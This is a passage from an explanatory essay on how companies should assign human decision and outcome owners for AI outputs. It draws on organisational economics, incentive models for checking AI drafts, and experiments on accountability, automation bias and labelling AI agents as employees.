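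Fama and Jensen also explain that it's efficient for one person to do everything when only one or a few people hold the relevant knowledge and it's hard to pass on. A separate approver would then know less than the person making the proposal and would mostly add delay. The organisation still needs protection against self-serving decisions. Sole proprietorships and small partnerships get it by having the people who decide also bear the losses. But the firm must then choose decision makers partly for their wealth, and people with their own money at stake tend to avoid risky projects even when those would cut costs.

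AI users often have the knowledge to judge an output but don't bear the loss if it is wrong. A maintenance engineer may be the only person who can judge an AI system's repair plan for an old pump, but if the pump floods the plant, her employer pays. Fama and Jensen expect even small nonprofits to separate management from control, because the one or two people who may have all the relevant knowledge don't bear the financial loss. A small team is therefore not enough reason to give one person both roles.

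Professional partnerships in law, accounting and medicine combine the two roles for individual cases. The professionals who know the client make most decisions without anyone else ratifying them. In exchange, the partners share liability for one another's actions, which gives each a reason to consult and monitor colleagues. Fama and Jensen think this arrangement suits services in which it is easy to tell whose work was poor. In large partnerships, a committee makes the bigger decisions.

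Their evidence is that these forms of organisation have survived. They didn't compare error rates with and without a separate approver, and a form may survive for other reasons, such as a legal requirement.

### Segregation of duties

Auditors reached a similar rule by thinking about fraud. US federal agencies follow the Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. Under it, managers should consider having different people approve a transaction, hold the money or goods, and keep the books. In a textbook example that Fama and Jensen cite, the person who bills customers should not also receive or record their payments.

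Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. If one employee can change the agent's instructions, approve its payments and edit its log, he can add his own bank account to the list of suppliers, approve the transfer and delete the log entry. If these powers are split among three people, he needs accomplices. GAO concedes that segregation of duties can't rule out collusion. A second AI agent that reviews the first one adds little protection if the same employee writes the instructions for both.

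A firm of three people may not have enough staff to split the roles. GAO then expects managers to design other controls. For example, an outside accountant could check a sample of payments each month. Two colleagues can also approve each other's proposals, since Fama and Jensen object only when one person has exclusive management and control of the *same* decision. This works less well if the two are close friends.

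### The case for one person

One person can hold both roles when she sees the results of her decisions soon and can easily fix mistakes. For example, a product manager at an online shop approves AI-written descriptions on Monday, and by Friday she can see which products customers are returning because the description was wrong. She can correct the text in a minute. Adding a second owner would cost more than the mistakes do, and would let her blame someone else for them.

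The controllability principle in management accounting seems to support giving both roles to one person. *Perception of the Controllability Principle and its Consequences for Budgetary Control* (Machida and Oshika, 2021) explains that under this principle, authority and responsibility should match, so a company should judge managers only on what they can control. A single owner who can approve, correct and stop an output easily meets this standard. Haas meets it less well because he answers for the effects of letters that Tully approves.

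The evidence for the principle is mixed. Machida and Oshika review earlier research which found that applying it reduced conflict between managers' roles and so indirectly improved their results. But *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (Simons, 2010) found that managers were accountable for more than they controlled in most of the situations studied, and suggests that their superiors want this because it encourages innovation. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021) followed the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013 and reports that senior management deliberately created this mismatch to stimulate initiative. Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey of 432 managers and reports the researchers' argument that a lack of control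 can also have positive effects.

Machida and Oshika surveyed 1,000 managers at Japanese firms. Those who felt less in control used budgets more. They also trusted their superiors more and, through that trust, were more inclined to help colleagues, which was associated with better performance. The managers rated their own performance in a single survey, so the results can't show that having less control made them perform better.

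Making Haas answer for more than he controls is thus acceptable if the purpose is to get him to work with the credit desk and the data team. But in one study that Machida and Oshika describe, managers were more willing to be judged on the state of the economy than on what other departments did. An outcome owner may accept answering for the effects of a recession but still resent answering for approvals he had no power to stop.

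### The case for two

Conflict of interest is the strongest reason to split the roles. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers had incentives to lend as much as possible. Risk managers drew a fixed salary, never spoke to the borrowers and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. An officer could approve a safe-looking loan alone. If the borrower's rating was poor or the loan was large relative to the value of the home, a risk manager made the final decision.

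From May 2009, the bank's loan officers could still approve borrowers with a rating of 5 by themselves for loans worth 90% to 100% of the home's value, but borrowers with a rating of 6, who were riskier, needed a risk manager's approval. Within two years, 2.54% of the riskier group had defaulted, compared with 4.36% of the other group. Allowing for the general trend across ratings, Berg estimates that involving a risk manager cut the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points. Defaults also dropped abruptly in May 2009 among the kinds of loan that had just come under the rule, with no similar drop among the others.

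Risk managers could have reduced defaults by refusing almost everyone, but they accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. Berg's rough calculation suggests that the loans they refused would have lost money.

This is good evidence for separating the person who wants the loan from the person who approves it, but not for separating approval from its consequences, because the risk managers both had the final say and took the blame for defaults. Berg can't fully separate the effect of opposing incentives from the effect of a second look. Risk managers helped experienced and inexperienced loan officers equally, so they probably didn't help just by knowing more than the loan officers. But no loans went to a second officer with the same incentive to lend, which would have been the cleanest test.

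A conflict of interest can also affect honest people. *Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking* reports an experiment in which commercial loan officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than when their pay depended on performance. A decision owner with a sales bonus may become lenient without noticing.

A fixed rule doesn't remove the conflict either if the interested person supplies the inputs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied lending decisions based entirely on hard data. Officers with volume incentives repeatedly tried to get a loan over the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. Someone who wants a yes from an AI system can reword the request until they get one. The company should keep a record of every attempt, and the person who made the attempts should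 not approve the result.

Another reason to split the roles is that faults can take years to appear. If an adviser approves an AI-drafted pension plan, its faults may not show for ten years, long after she has changed jobs. If she held both roles, nobody is watching the plan once she leaves. In Haas's case at the bank, the fault was visible only across hundreds of letters that several officers had approved, and none of them saw enough refusals to notice it. Sometimes the two roles also need different expertise. A lawyer can judge whether an AI-drafted supply contract is sound, but the warehouse manager knows whether the parts arrive.

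### What makes an owner check?

A small model shows how much depends on who bears the loss. The figures are invented for illustration. An AI system drafts purchase contracts for a manufacturer, and each draft has a 2% chance of containing an error that will cost $50,000. A check takes $100 of the decision owner's time and catches 80% of errors. Its value to the company is

0.02 × 0.80 × $50,000 = $800,

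or eight times its cost.

If the owner personally pays a share *s* of any loss, she gains *s* × $800 from a check that costs her $100. She therefore checks only if *s* exceeds 12.5%. At that share, one missed error costs her $6,250, which few employees would agree to.

Sharing the loss among more people weakens each person's incentive to check. If eight people share it equally, each bears 12.5% and none gains by checking. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates the general result, which the economist Bengt Holmstrom published in 1982. If nobody can see how much effort each member makes and the group must divide exactly what it produces, no way of dividing it will generally lead everyone to make the right effort. The group may need monitoring, penalties or someone who keeps whatever is left after the others receive fixed pay.

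Two owners who each bear half the loss can also let errors through. Either would check if the other didn't, since their half of the $800 is $400 and a check costs $100. But once one of them has checked, only 0.4% of drafts still contain an error. A second, independent check is then worth $160 to the company but only $80 to the person who makes it, so the company gets one check even though a second would save more than it costs. It may get none if diffusion of responsibility leads each owner to rely on the other to check.

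An owner who bears none of the loss has no financial reason to check, so the company has to review whether she did. Suppose checking a contract costs her $100, and an auditor examines one contract in ten and can always tell whether she checked it. Skipping a check then carries a 10% chance of a penalty, so she will check if the penalty costs her more than $1,000. If the auditor notices only half of the skipped checks among the contracts examined, the penalty must cost her more than $2,000. The penalty could be a lost bonus or a worse appraisal.

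Better AI makes it harder to motivate people through results, but doesn't affect the audit:

| AI error rate | Value of a check to the company | Share of the loss the owner must bear | Bonus needed for each correct contract | Penalty needed with a 10% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $800 | 12.5% | $6,250 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $400 | 25% | $12,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | $200 | 50% | $25,000 | $1,000 |
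| 0.25% | $100 | 100% | $50,000 | $1,000 |

The bonuses are very large because the AI is nearly always right, so the company pays them on almost every contract whether or not anyone has checked it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on whether the final output is correct, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, however complicated the payment formula. With a simple payment for each correct item, it grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. They build on work by Bastani and Cachon, who had shown that the required pay grows without limit for a narrower set of payment schemes.

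Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus to anyone who catches one. If 5% of the manufacturer's drafts contain a planted error and a check catches 80% of them, checking is worthwhile for the owner once the bonus exceeds $2,500, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody must make sure none reaches a supplier. If the AI's error rate is below 0.25%, though, checking every contract costs the company more than it saves.

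Effort also matters when the owner could work out a better answer than the AI's. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's advice if the expected gain from solving the problem independently is smaller than the effort required. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the person would be right 95% of the time, and working out the answer takes effort equivalent to $100. Solving the problem independently is then worthwhile only if the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to more than $2,000. Below that, a rational owner accepts the AI's answer even though their own would be more likely to be right.

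These models leave out professional pride, which also motivates people to check. Experiments on process and outcome accountability test how people actually respond to being answerable.

### Which facts should count in judging an owner?

With one owner or two, the company still has to judge them afterwards. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which facts are worth using if nobody can observe a person's effort directly. An additional signal is valuable if and only if it is informative about what the person did, given what the result already reveals. In symbols, let *x* be the result, *y* the signal and *a* the person's action. The signal adds nothing if the joint probability can be written as

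*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*),

because, once the result is known, the signal no longer depends on the action.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine keeps running, but the machine can also stop because of a part he can't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control.

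For Tully, a log showing whether she opened the plumber's invoices is informative, and so is evidence of whether anyone had warned her about how the system handles them. Default rates at other banks can also be informative. She doesn't control them, but they help show how much of her own record is due to the economy. Holmstrom's test therefore admits some facts that a strict reading of the controllability principle would exclude.

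The test also shows when results are a fair measure of a decision owner. In the contract example, an owner who checks lets through an error in 0.4% of contracts, compared with 2% for one who doesn't. One bad contract is weak evidence about either owner. Over 100 contracts, the chance of at least one error is 33% for the owner who checks and 87% for the one who doesn't. A company can learn something from the results of an owner who approves 100 contracts a month, but for an owner who approves two a year, it has to look at how she made each decision.

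Holmstrom notes that organisations can save money by investigating only after a bad result, or by inspecting at random. Even rare inspections will work if they are precise and penalties can be high. For AI outputs, random inspection has an advantage because it can catch an owner who approved a file without reading it, even if the result happened to be good.

*A teaching note on the controllability "Principle" and performance measurement* uses the example of preparing items before final assembly to explain that a measure of an intermediate task may be informative about what an employee did but not useful for evaluation. Checking an AI draft is also an intermediate task, so a company shouldn't put every review statistic into a reviewer's appraisal.

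### How a split fails, and how to repair it

The worst split is one in which the decision owner has no stake in the result and the outcome owner has no say in the decision. Suppose a lawyer approves the manufacturer's AI-drafted contracts, bears none of the losses and never faces an audit. Under the model's assumptions, she approves them unread, at an expected loss of $1,000 per contract. A $100 check would reduce the expected total to $300, including the cost of the check. The warehouse manager, who is the outcome owner, would want the check but can't order it.

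Then a new version of the model raises the error rate to 10% and the expected loss per contract to $5,000. The warehouse manager notices, but only the lawyer can stop the contracts. At 20 contracts a week, each week he spends persuading her costs the company an extra $80,000.

The outcome owner needs a veto, or at least the right to take the matter to someone who must decide quickly. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows a practical version of this in software, with sample rules from Google for an online game. The service may fail on 0.1% of requests, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, its "error budget" is 1,000 errors. If it exceeds that budget, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

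A limit set in advance also restrains the person with the veto, who will tend to refuse too much if they take the blame for failures and get no credit for successes. In Berg's study, risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications. Some room for judgement is still useful. In a worked example from Google Cloud, a single outage uses 70% of a service's 30-day error budget, and other errors push the total over the limit. The reliability engineers can still let releases continue if they judge that kind of fault to be rare enough.

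The decision owner needs to hear about the results, preferably soon. *Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking* found that strong incentives made loan officers screen applications more carefully and lend more profitably, but deferring their pay weakened the effect. Haas could send Tully every refusal the bank reversed that month, with the file she saw. At Google, according to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, developers keep some contact with the live service, such as by being on call during business hours. Under Thurgood's policy, any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority action to address the cause. The policy states that it isn't meant as a punishment, which probably makes people more willing to report what went wrong.

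A written handover prevents later arguments about who could have done what. In four experiments, Gay, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, found that superiors and subordinates can disagree about how controllable an outcome was even when the actual degree of control is the same. The bank's note could be short:

> From 1 April, Peter Haas answers for what happens to refused applicants. He may suspend refusals to any group of applicants without Joan Tully's consent, but he may not change the lending rules. A known weakness of the system is that it may misread irregular invoices. Two complaints are open.

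If Haas leaves, his successor should read the note and agree to it before taking over.

Finally, the two owners will sometimes disagree, and the company should decide beforehand who settles it. In Thurgood's policy, that person is the chief technology officer. It shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on the answer, such as a sales director. While the owners wait for a decision, use of the output should stop if it could do irreversible harm, but can continue if the harm is small and reversible.

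### Four cases

The table applies these tests to typical versions of four cases. Different facts would change the answers.

| Case | Who has the knowledge and control? | How soon and how clearly do results appear? | Is there a conflict of interest? | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads a scan with AI | The radiologist, who can overrule the AI | Often late; harm may be permanent | Pressure to read quickly | One for each scan; a separate outcome owner for the AI tool across the department |
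| Automated loan refusals | Credit, compliance and data staff each have part | Late, and wrong refusals are hard to see | Likely if pay depends on volume or cost savings | Two, with a right for the outcome owner to suspend refusals |
| AI-written code | The engineer knows the change; others may run the service | Often within minutes; usually reversible | Pressure to release | One for routine changes; two for payments, security or personal data |
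| A marketing campaign | The marketing manager | Within days; easy to stop | Sales targets | One within a spending limit; two if the claims could cause serious harm |

The radiologist is like the professionals in Fama and Jensen's partnerships. She knows the patient's scan best, and a second owner for every reading would mostly repeat her work. But she may not learn for a year that she missed a tumour, and she may see too few cases to notice that the AI tool often misses small fractures in older patients. The head of imaging can look for that pattern across all the department's scans and should be able to withdraw the tool.

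Loan refusals need an outcome owner who looks for errors. A wrongly approved loan shows up as a default, but after a wrong refusal the bank never learns whether the plumber would have repaid. Berg measured defaults, so we can learn little from his study about how many good borrowers the risk managers turned away. Haas could ask a second credit officer to make a fresh decision on a sample of refused applications without seeing the AI's reasons.

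An engineer who approves AI-written code and is on call for it will soon hear about a mistake, and can usually restore the previous version. That's a good reason to give her both roles for a change to a page layout. Restoring the previous version won't undo a leak of customer records or recover money sent to the wrong account, so changes to systems that handle customer data or payments need a different person in each role, even if the company's code review rules don't require it.

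The marketing manager has a conflict of interest, since she wants sales. She can still hold both roles for a $5,000 garden chair campaign, because the spending limit keeps the damage small and she can withdraw a bad advertisement the same day. If the AI system writes an offer of interest-free credit to 200,000 people, someone outside marketing should be the decision owner. She can remain the outcome owner, but complaints should also go to whoever approved the offer.

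## Does being held accountable make people judge AI output more carefully?

Accountability sometimes makes people more careful, depending on what they have to answer for and whether they have a way to do better. Even a large penalty for skipping a check doesn't always work. In experiments, accountability has improved accuracy in some tasks, made no difference in others and occasionally done harm. Most of these experiments didn't involve AI, and the few that did tested something other than naming owners.

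Psychologists distinguish two main kinds of accountability. Under process accountability, an evaluator judges only how someone made a decision, and under outcome accountability, only how it turned out. A hybrid scheme covers both. Joan Tully, the bank's decision owner, is under process accountability. Peter Haas, the outcome owner, is under something closer to a hybrid, since he answers for results and for what he did about them.

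### Having to explain a judgement

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Participants who expected to answer for their results made noisier judgements, which varied more for reasons unrelated to the right answer, and were no more accurate. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) quotes their comparison of this kind of accountability to shouting "get a hit" to a baseball batter, who already wants a hit and isn't told how to swing.

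Findings like this persuaded many researchers that organisations should hold people to account for their process. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged that view with three experiments in which people made judgements from several clues. They compared two kinds of task:

- In an *elemental* task, each clue adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A lender might give an applicant two points for each year in business and take away three for each missed payment.
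- In a *configural* task, the meaning of one clue depends on another. Two months without income is a bad sign for someone with a monthly salary, but says little about a plumber who sends a few large invoices a year.

Process accountability consistently produced better judgements than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues' explanation is that having to justify themselves helps people work out how much each clue should count, but doesn't help them judge a case by its overall resemblance to cases they remember. The effects also depended on a person's analytical intelligence and style of thinking.

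The fault that hurt the plumber was configural. If the laboratory result carries over, requiring Tully to write down her reasons would help her add up debts and missed payments correctly, but might not help her notice that the system's output was wrong about how a plumber gets paid. Showing her a few similar files that the bank had already corrected would probably help more with that.

Even the benefit in simple tasks isn't certain. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested both kinds of task and asked participants to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. Participants didn't become more or less accurate in either task or change how they made their judgements, but they felt less confident on the trials where they had to justify them.

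### A ten-month forecasting tournament

These laboratory studies gave people little time to learn from their mistakes. Chang and colleagues followed 1,850 people through a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean long-range missile test before 1 June 2015. They chose from 137 questions and could revise each forecast until the question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

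Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute course on good forecasting. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three schemes:

- *Outcome.* Only accuracy counted. Forecasters received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month.
- *Process.* Only the quality of the work counted. Half of a monthly score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings of the forecasters' written reasons by trained forecasters outside the experiment.
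- *Hybrid.* Accuracy and process had equal weight.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives 75% to the option that turns out to be right and 25% to the other, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. For each score, the last column of the table shows the probability a person would have to assign to the right answer on every two-option question to get that score.

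| Scheme | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The outcome group did best, the opposite of what Siegel-Jacobs and Yates would suggest. Among individuals, the differences were smaller. Forecasters under process accountability scored 0.018 worse on average than those under outcome accountability, and the hybrid scheme did about as well as the outcome scheme. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions. The gap appeared on later questions, which suggests that the outcome group was learning from its scores.

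Forecasters in the process group found out how each question turned out, but didn't get their accuracy scores until the season ended. So the outcome group may have improved because it had better feedback, rather than because it had to answer for results.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. The scores were 0.282 with outcome accountability and 0.411 without any, a gap about twice as large as the one between outcome and process accountability. This comparison is weaker evidence because the participants came from a separate recruitment drive, and Chang and colleagues caution that they didn't assign people to the no-accountability group at random. That group also received no training or feedback. The lack of feedback might explain the gap. The lack of training probably doesn't, because untrained forecasters under outcome accountability did as well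 as trained ones.

Measuring and rewarding the habits of good reviewers may not make people review AI output better. The process scheme's designers had three years of data on which habits correlated with accuracy, and they kept the exact formula secret from the forecasters. In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often forecast more accurately. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines was the least accurate. Similarly, good reviewers may open more files than poor ones, but if the bank rewards Tully for opening files, she may open more without judging any of them better.

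One clear advantage of process accountability was that people explained their reasoning more usefully. Other forecasters changed their estimates 10.6% of the times they read a justification from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. In all the groups, 85% of these changes were improvements. Written reasons matter when one person decides and another has to deal with the results. If Haas can see why Tully refused an applicant, he has a better chance of spotting what she and the system both missed.

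A hybrid scheme therefore looks sensible for a decision owner, since individuals lost little or no accuracy under it and gave better explanations. But the tournament was unusually good for learning, because every question had a clear answer within months and the participants were highly educated people who chose to forecast in their spare time. The bank can't give Tully an accuracy score, because it doesn't find out which of her refusals were wrong.

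### Judging a decision after seeing the result

Evaluators struggle to ignore a result they already know, even if their organisation has promised to judge decision owners only on their process. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked people to rate decisions by doctors and gamblers. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition had a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Some participants read that he recovered and others that he died. The doctor's information and reasoning were the same in both versions.

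Baron and Hershey found that participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better, and the person who made it as more competent, when the result was good. This outcome bias affected even the participants who, when asked, agreed that the result shouldn't change their ratings.

Judging a decision by its outcome is a bias only if the evaluator knows everything the decision maker knew. If an auditor can't tell whether Tully opened the plumber's invoices, a bad result is some evidence that she didn't, as Holmstrom's work on incentives implies. In the bypass case, the participants had all the relevant facts, so the patient's death was no evidence of how good the decision was.

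Outcome bias also affects how owners behave beforehand. If Tully expects the auditor to be harsher whenever a customer complains, she is partly under outcome accountability, whatever the bank's policy. She may grant loans she ought to refuse, because an applicant who gets the money won't complain. The bank can reduce the bias by giving the auditor only the file, the AI draft and Tully's note, and asking for a written verdict before revealing what happened.

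### Automation bias

Reviewing a machine's output differs from making a judgement alone, because the machine has already given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on that answer too much. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Tully would make this error if the bank's software overlooked a forged payslip and she didn't look for one. Automation bias also leads to errors of commission, when people follow the system even though better information contradicts it. Tully would make this error if the software recommended refusal because of low income and she agreed, although the bank statements showed otherwise.

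In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Participants did simulated monitoring tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, and could check it against more reliable information. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Omission errors came from lapses in attention, while commission errors came partly from not taking other information into account and partly from believing that the aid had better judgement.

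This is the most encouraging result for naming a decision owner, but it's old. The aid gave simple prompts, whereas a language model produces a fluent letter with reasons in it. A reviewer may have only a thick file to check the letter against, with no independent instrument.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's participants improved when they had to answer for accuracy, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's participants didn't improve when they had to answer for results. The findings may differ because accountability for results helps only people who have a way to improve them. In the monitoring task they could look at the more reliable source, and in the forecasting tournament they could learn from their scores. People guessing at someone else's attitudes could do neither. The ability to verify AI output also matters in the theoretical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, where arbitrarily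 small differences in that ability can lead to sharply different behaviour when institutions judge workers by results. So before the bank makes Tully answerable for a draft, it should make sure that she can check it.

### When the AI is called an employee

The most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), is about what companies call their AI systems. The team, which included researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for a survey and the experiment. In the survey, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational chart or on a chart of its work processes.

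About a week later, the managers could take part in the experiment. Of the 857 who did, 44 failed a simple attention check, which left 813 for the analysis. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but Wiles and colleagues randomly varied who had supposedly written them:

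- *An AI tool.* The manager had used it to draft the documents.
- *An AI employee.* "ALEX-3" had joined the manager's team six months earlier, reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart.
- *A human employee.* "Alex" had the same position as ALEX-3 but was a person.

To measure how well people reviewed, Wiles and colleagues used an F1 score, which combines two things. Recall is the share of the real errors that a reviewer catches, and precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that point to real errors:

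F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a budget contains ten errors and a manager flags six passages, four of them correctly. Her recall is 40%, her precision is 67% and her F1 score is 0.50. Managers in the AI tool group did about as well, with an average F1 score of 0.48. They caught only 41% of the errors, so careful review was rare regardless of the label.

Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The estimated effect on the F1 score was −0.003 (standard error 0.019, 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03). The label could have had a small average effect, but probably not a large one.

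The results look different for managers whose organisations already list AI agents on an org chart. In that group, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered the F1 score from 0.44 to about 0.37.

### Where the figure of 18% comes from

The experiment became widely known through an article in *Harvard Business Review*. BCG's notice of that article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It describes a study of more than 1,200 managers but doesn't mention that the result concerns a subgroup. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also omits the subgroup. A reader of either piece would conclude that the label makes managers in general more careless.

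Krass's more careful account, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, published by MIT, reports that the differences between the full groups were not statistically significant, and that "monitoring intensity" fell by 16% among managers whose organisations already had AI employees. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) also links the 18% to organisations with AI agents on their org charts.

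| Reported result | What it measures | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | All the main outcomes | All 813 managers |
| 16% less monitoring | F1 score, down about 0.07 from 0.44 | Managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart |
| 18% fewer errors found | Probably recall, down about 0.07 from 0.37 | The same managers |

The working paper doesn't contain the 18% figure. Its rounded numbers for recall give a fall of about 19%, so recall is the likely source. "Monitoring intensity" is a loose name for the F1 score, which measures how accurately people flagged errors, not how long or hard they looked. In absolute terms, a manager in this subgroup would catch about 30 errors in 100 instead of 37.

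The subgroup result and the overall result fit together arithmetically. In organisations without AI agents on a chart, the label raised the F1 score by a statistically insignificant 0.015. If these organisations account for 77% of managers, as in the survey, the average effect is

0.77 × 0.015 + 0.23 × (−0.069) = −0.004,

which matches the estimate that Wiles and colleagues plot for the full sample.

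If the subgroup's members came back for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 187 of them, or roughly 60 in each of the three groups. The difference in F1 effects between the two kinds of organisation has a p-value of about 0.03. That's suggestive, but the researchers measured many outcomes, and some differences of this size will appear by chance. The public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection among the main outcomes but doesn't mention a comparison by organisational chart. The detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers chose that comparison in advance.

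No one randomly assigned companies to put AI agents on their charts, either. Companies that do this are larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers in the study were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern of results, and none did. Some other difference between the companies could still explain it. The experiment shows that the label affects some managers at companies with AI agents on their charts, but it doesn't show that putting the agents there made those managers susceptible to the label.

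### Asking for a second review

Managers could also ask someone else to review the documents again. When asking carried no stakes, nearly all of them did. Wiles and colleagues then changed the rules so that managers who asked gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more than half. In organisations with AI agents on a chart, half of the managers in the AI tool group asked for the review, and labelling the AI an employee raised that share by 22 percentage points.

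Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, described this to Rogelberg as "people sort of passing the buck". But the average manager had caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was often the right decision. The working paper includes a measure of whether managers asked for help when they had done badly and refrained when they had done well, and in the same subgroup the AI employee label improved it by about 17 percentage points. These managers' own reviews were worse, but they were more likely to ask for a second review when they needed one.

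This could help a company, depending on whether the second reviewer reads the document from the beginning or relies on the first reviewer. A decision owner who passes a document on should therefore state which parts she checked and what she was unsure about.

In the full sample, the human employee and AI tool groups had practically the same F1 score, so people who distrust AI "employees" have no reason to think that a human name on the draft would have led to better checking in general. Some coverage of the experiment suggests otherwise, including HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which reports that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny.

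### Who takes the blame?

After the review, managers divided 100% of the accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leaders. In organisations with AI agents on their organisation chart, the AI employee label reduced the share managers assigned to themselves by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI system's share by about 8. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin, and that people at the manager's company say "Kevin made a mistake" when something goes wrong.

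This seems to contradict the bank-loan studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people held a human more responsible if their teammate was an AI. In one study, participants imagined that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 48, and those with a human teammate rated theirs at 41. In a study about loans that customers couldn't afford, the figures were 59 and 48. The effect was similar for falsifying customers' finances, a serious offence, and for a filing error that made colleagues work overtime.

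Nyilasy and colleagues also tested how much of this effect comes from people seeing the human as freer to choose than the AI. In the study of falsified finances and filing errors, that perception accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in responsibility. A threat to people's sense of their own worth didn't explain the effect.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile because they come from different comparisons. The main result from Wiles and colleagues compares an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI with a person. But Wiles and colleagues also had a human employee group, so their data allow a similar comparison.

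| Study and comparison | Change in responsibility that people assign to themselves |
|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues: AI teammate instead of a human colleague | Up 7 to 10 points |
| Wiles and colleagues: AI tool instead of a human employee, all organisations | Up 3 points, not significant |
| Wiles and colleagues: AI employee instead of a human employee, no AI agents on the chart | Up 4 points, not significant |
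| Wiles and colleagues: AI employee instead of a human employee, AI agents on the chart | Down 6 points |

In most organisations, the managers leaned slightly in the direction that Nyilasy and colleagues found. The exception is organisations that have given AI agents a formal place. This may be because people take more responsibility when they see the AI as a constrained tool than when their employer treats it as a colleague with its own job. The evidence for the exception is weak, since the difference between the last two rows has a p-value of about 0.06. The two teams also used different scales, and Nyilasy and colleagues asked about a harm that had already come to light.

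People who feel responsible for an AI output don't necessarily check it carefully. Nyilasy and colleagues measured only blame, while Wiles and colleagues measured both accountability and checking. In companies with fewer than about 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved 5.5 percentage points of accountability to the AI system without lowering the F1 score. A company can't assume that Tully will review drafts more carefully just because she would blame herself after a faulty letter went out.

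### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments compares naming two separate owners in advance with naming one or none. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the manager was the reviewer in all three groups, and only the supposed author changed. They reasonably recommend giving each AI agent an accountable human owner, but they didn't test this. Wiles also told HCAMag that "every agent is owned by a person" should be the rule.

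Researchers could test this directly by giving credit officers the same set of AI-drafted refusals with planted errors and randomly assigning each officer to one of three conditions: nobody is named as owner, the officer is named as owner of both the decision and its outcome, or the officer is named as owner of the decision and a colleague as owner of the outcome. The time limit and the description of the AI would also be the same in all three conditions.

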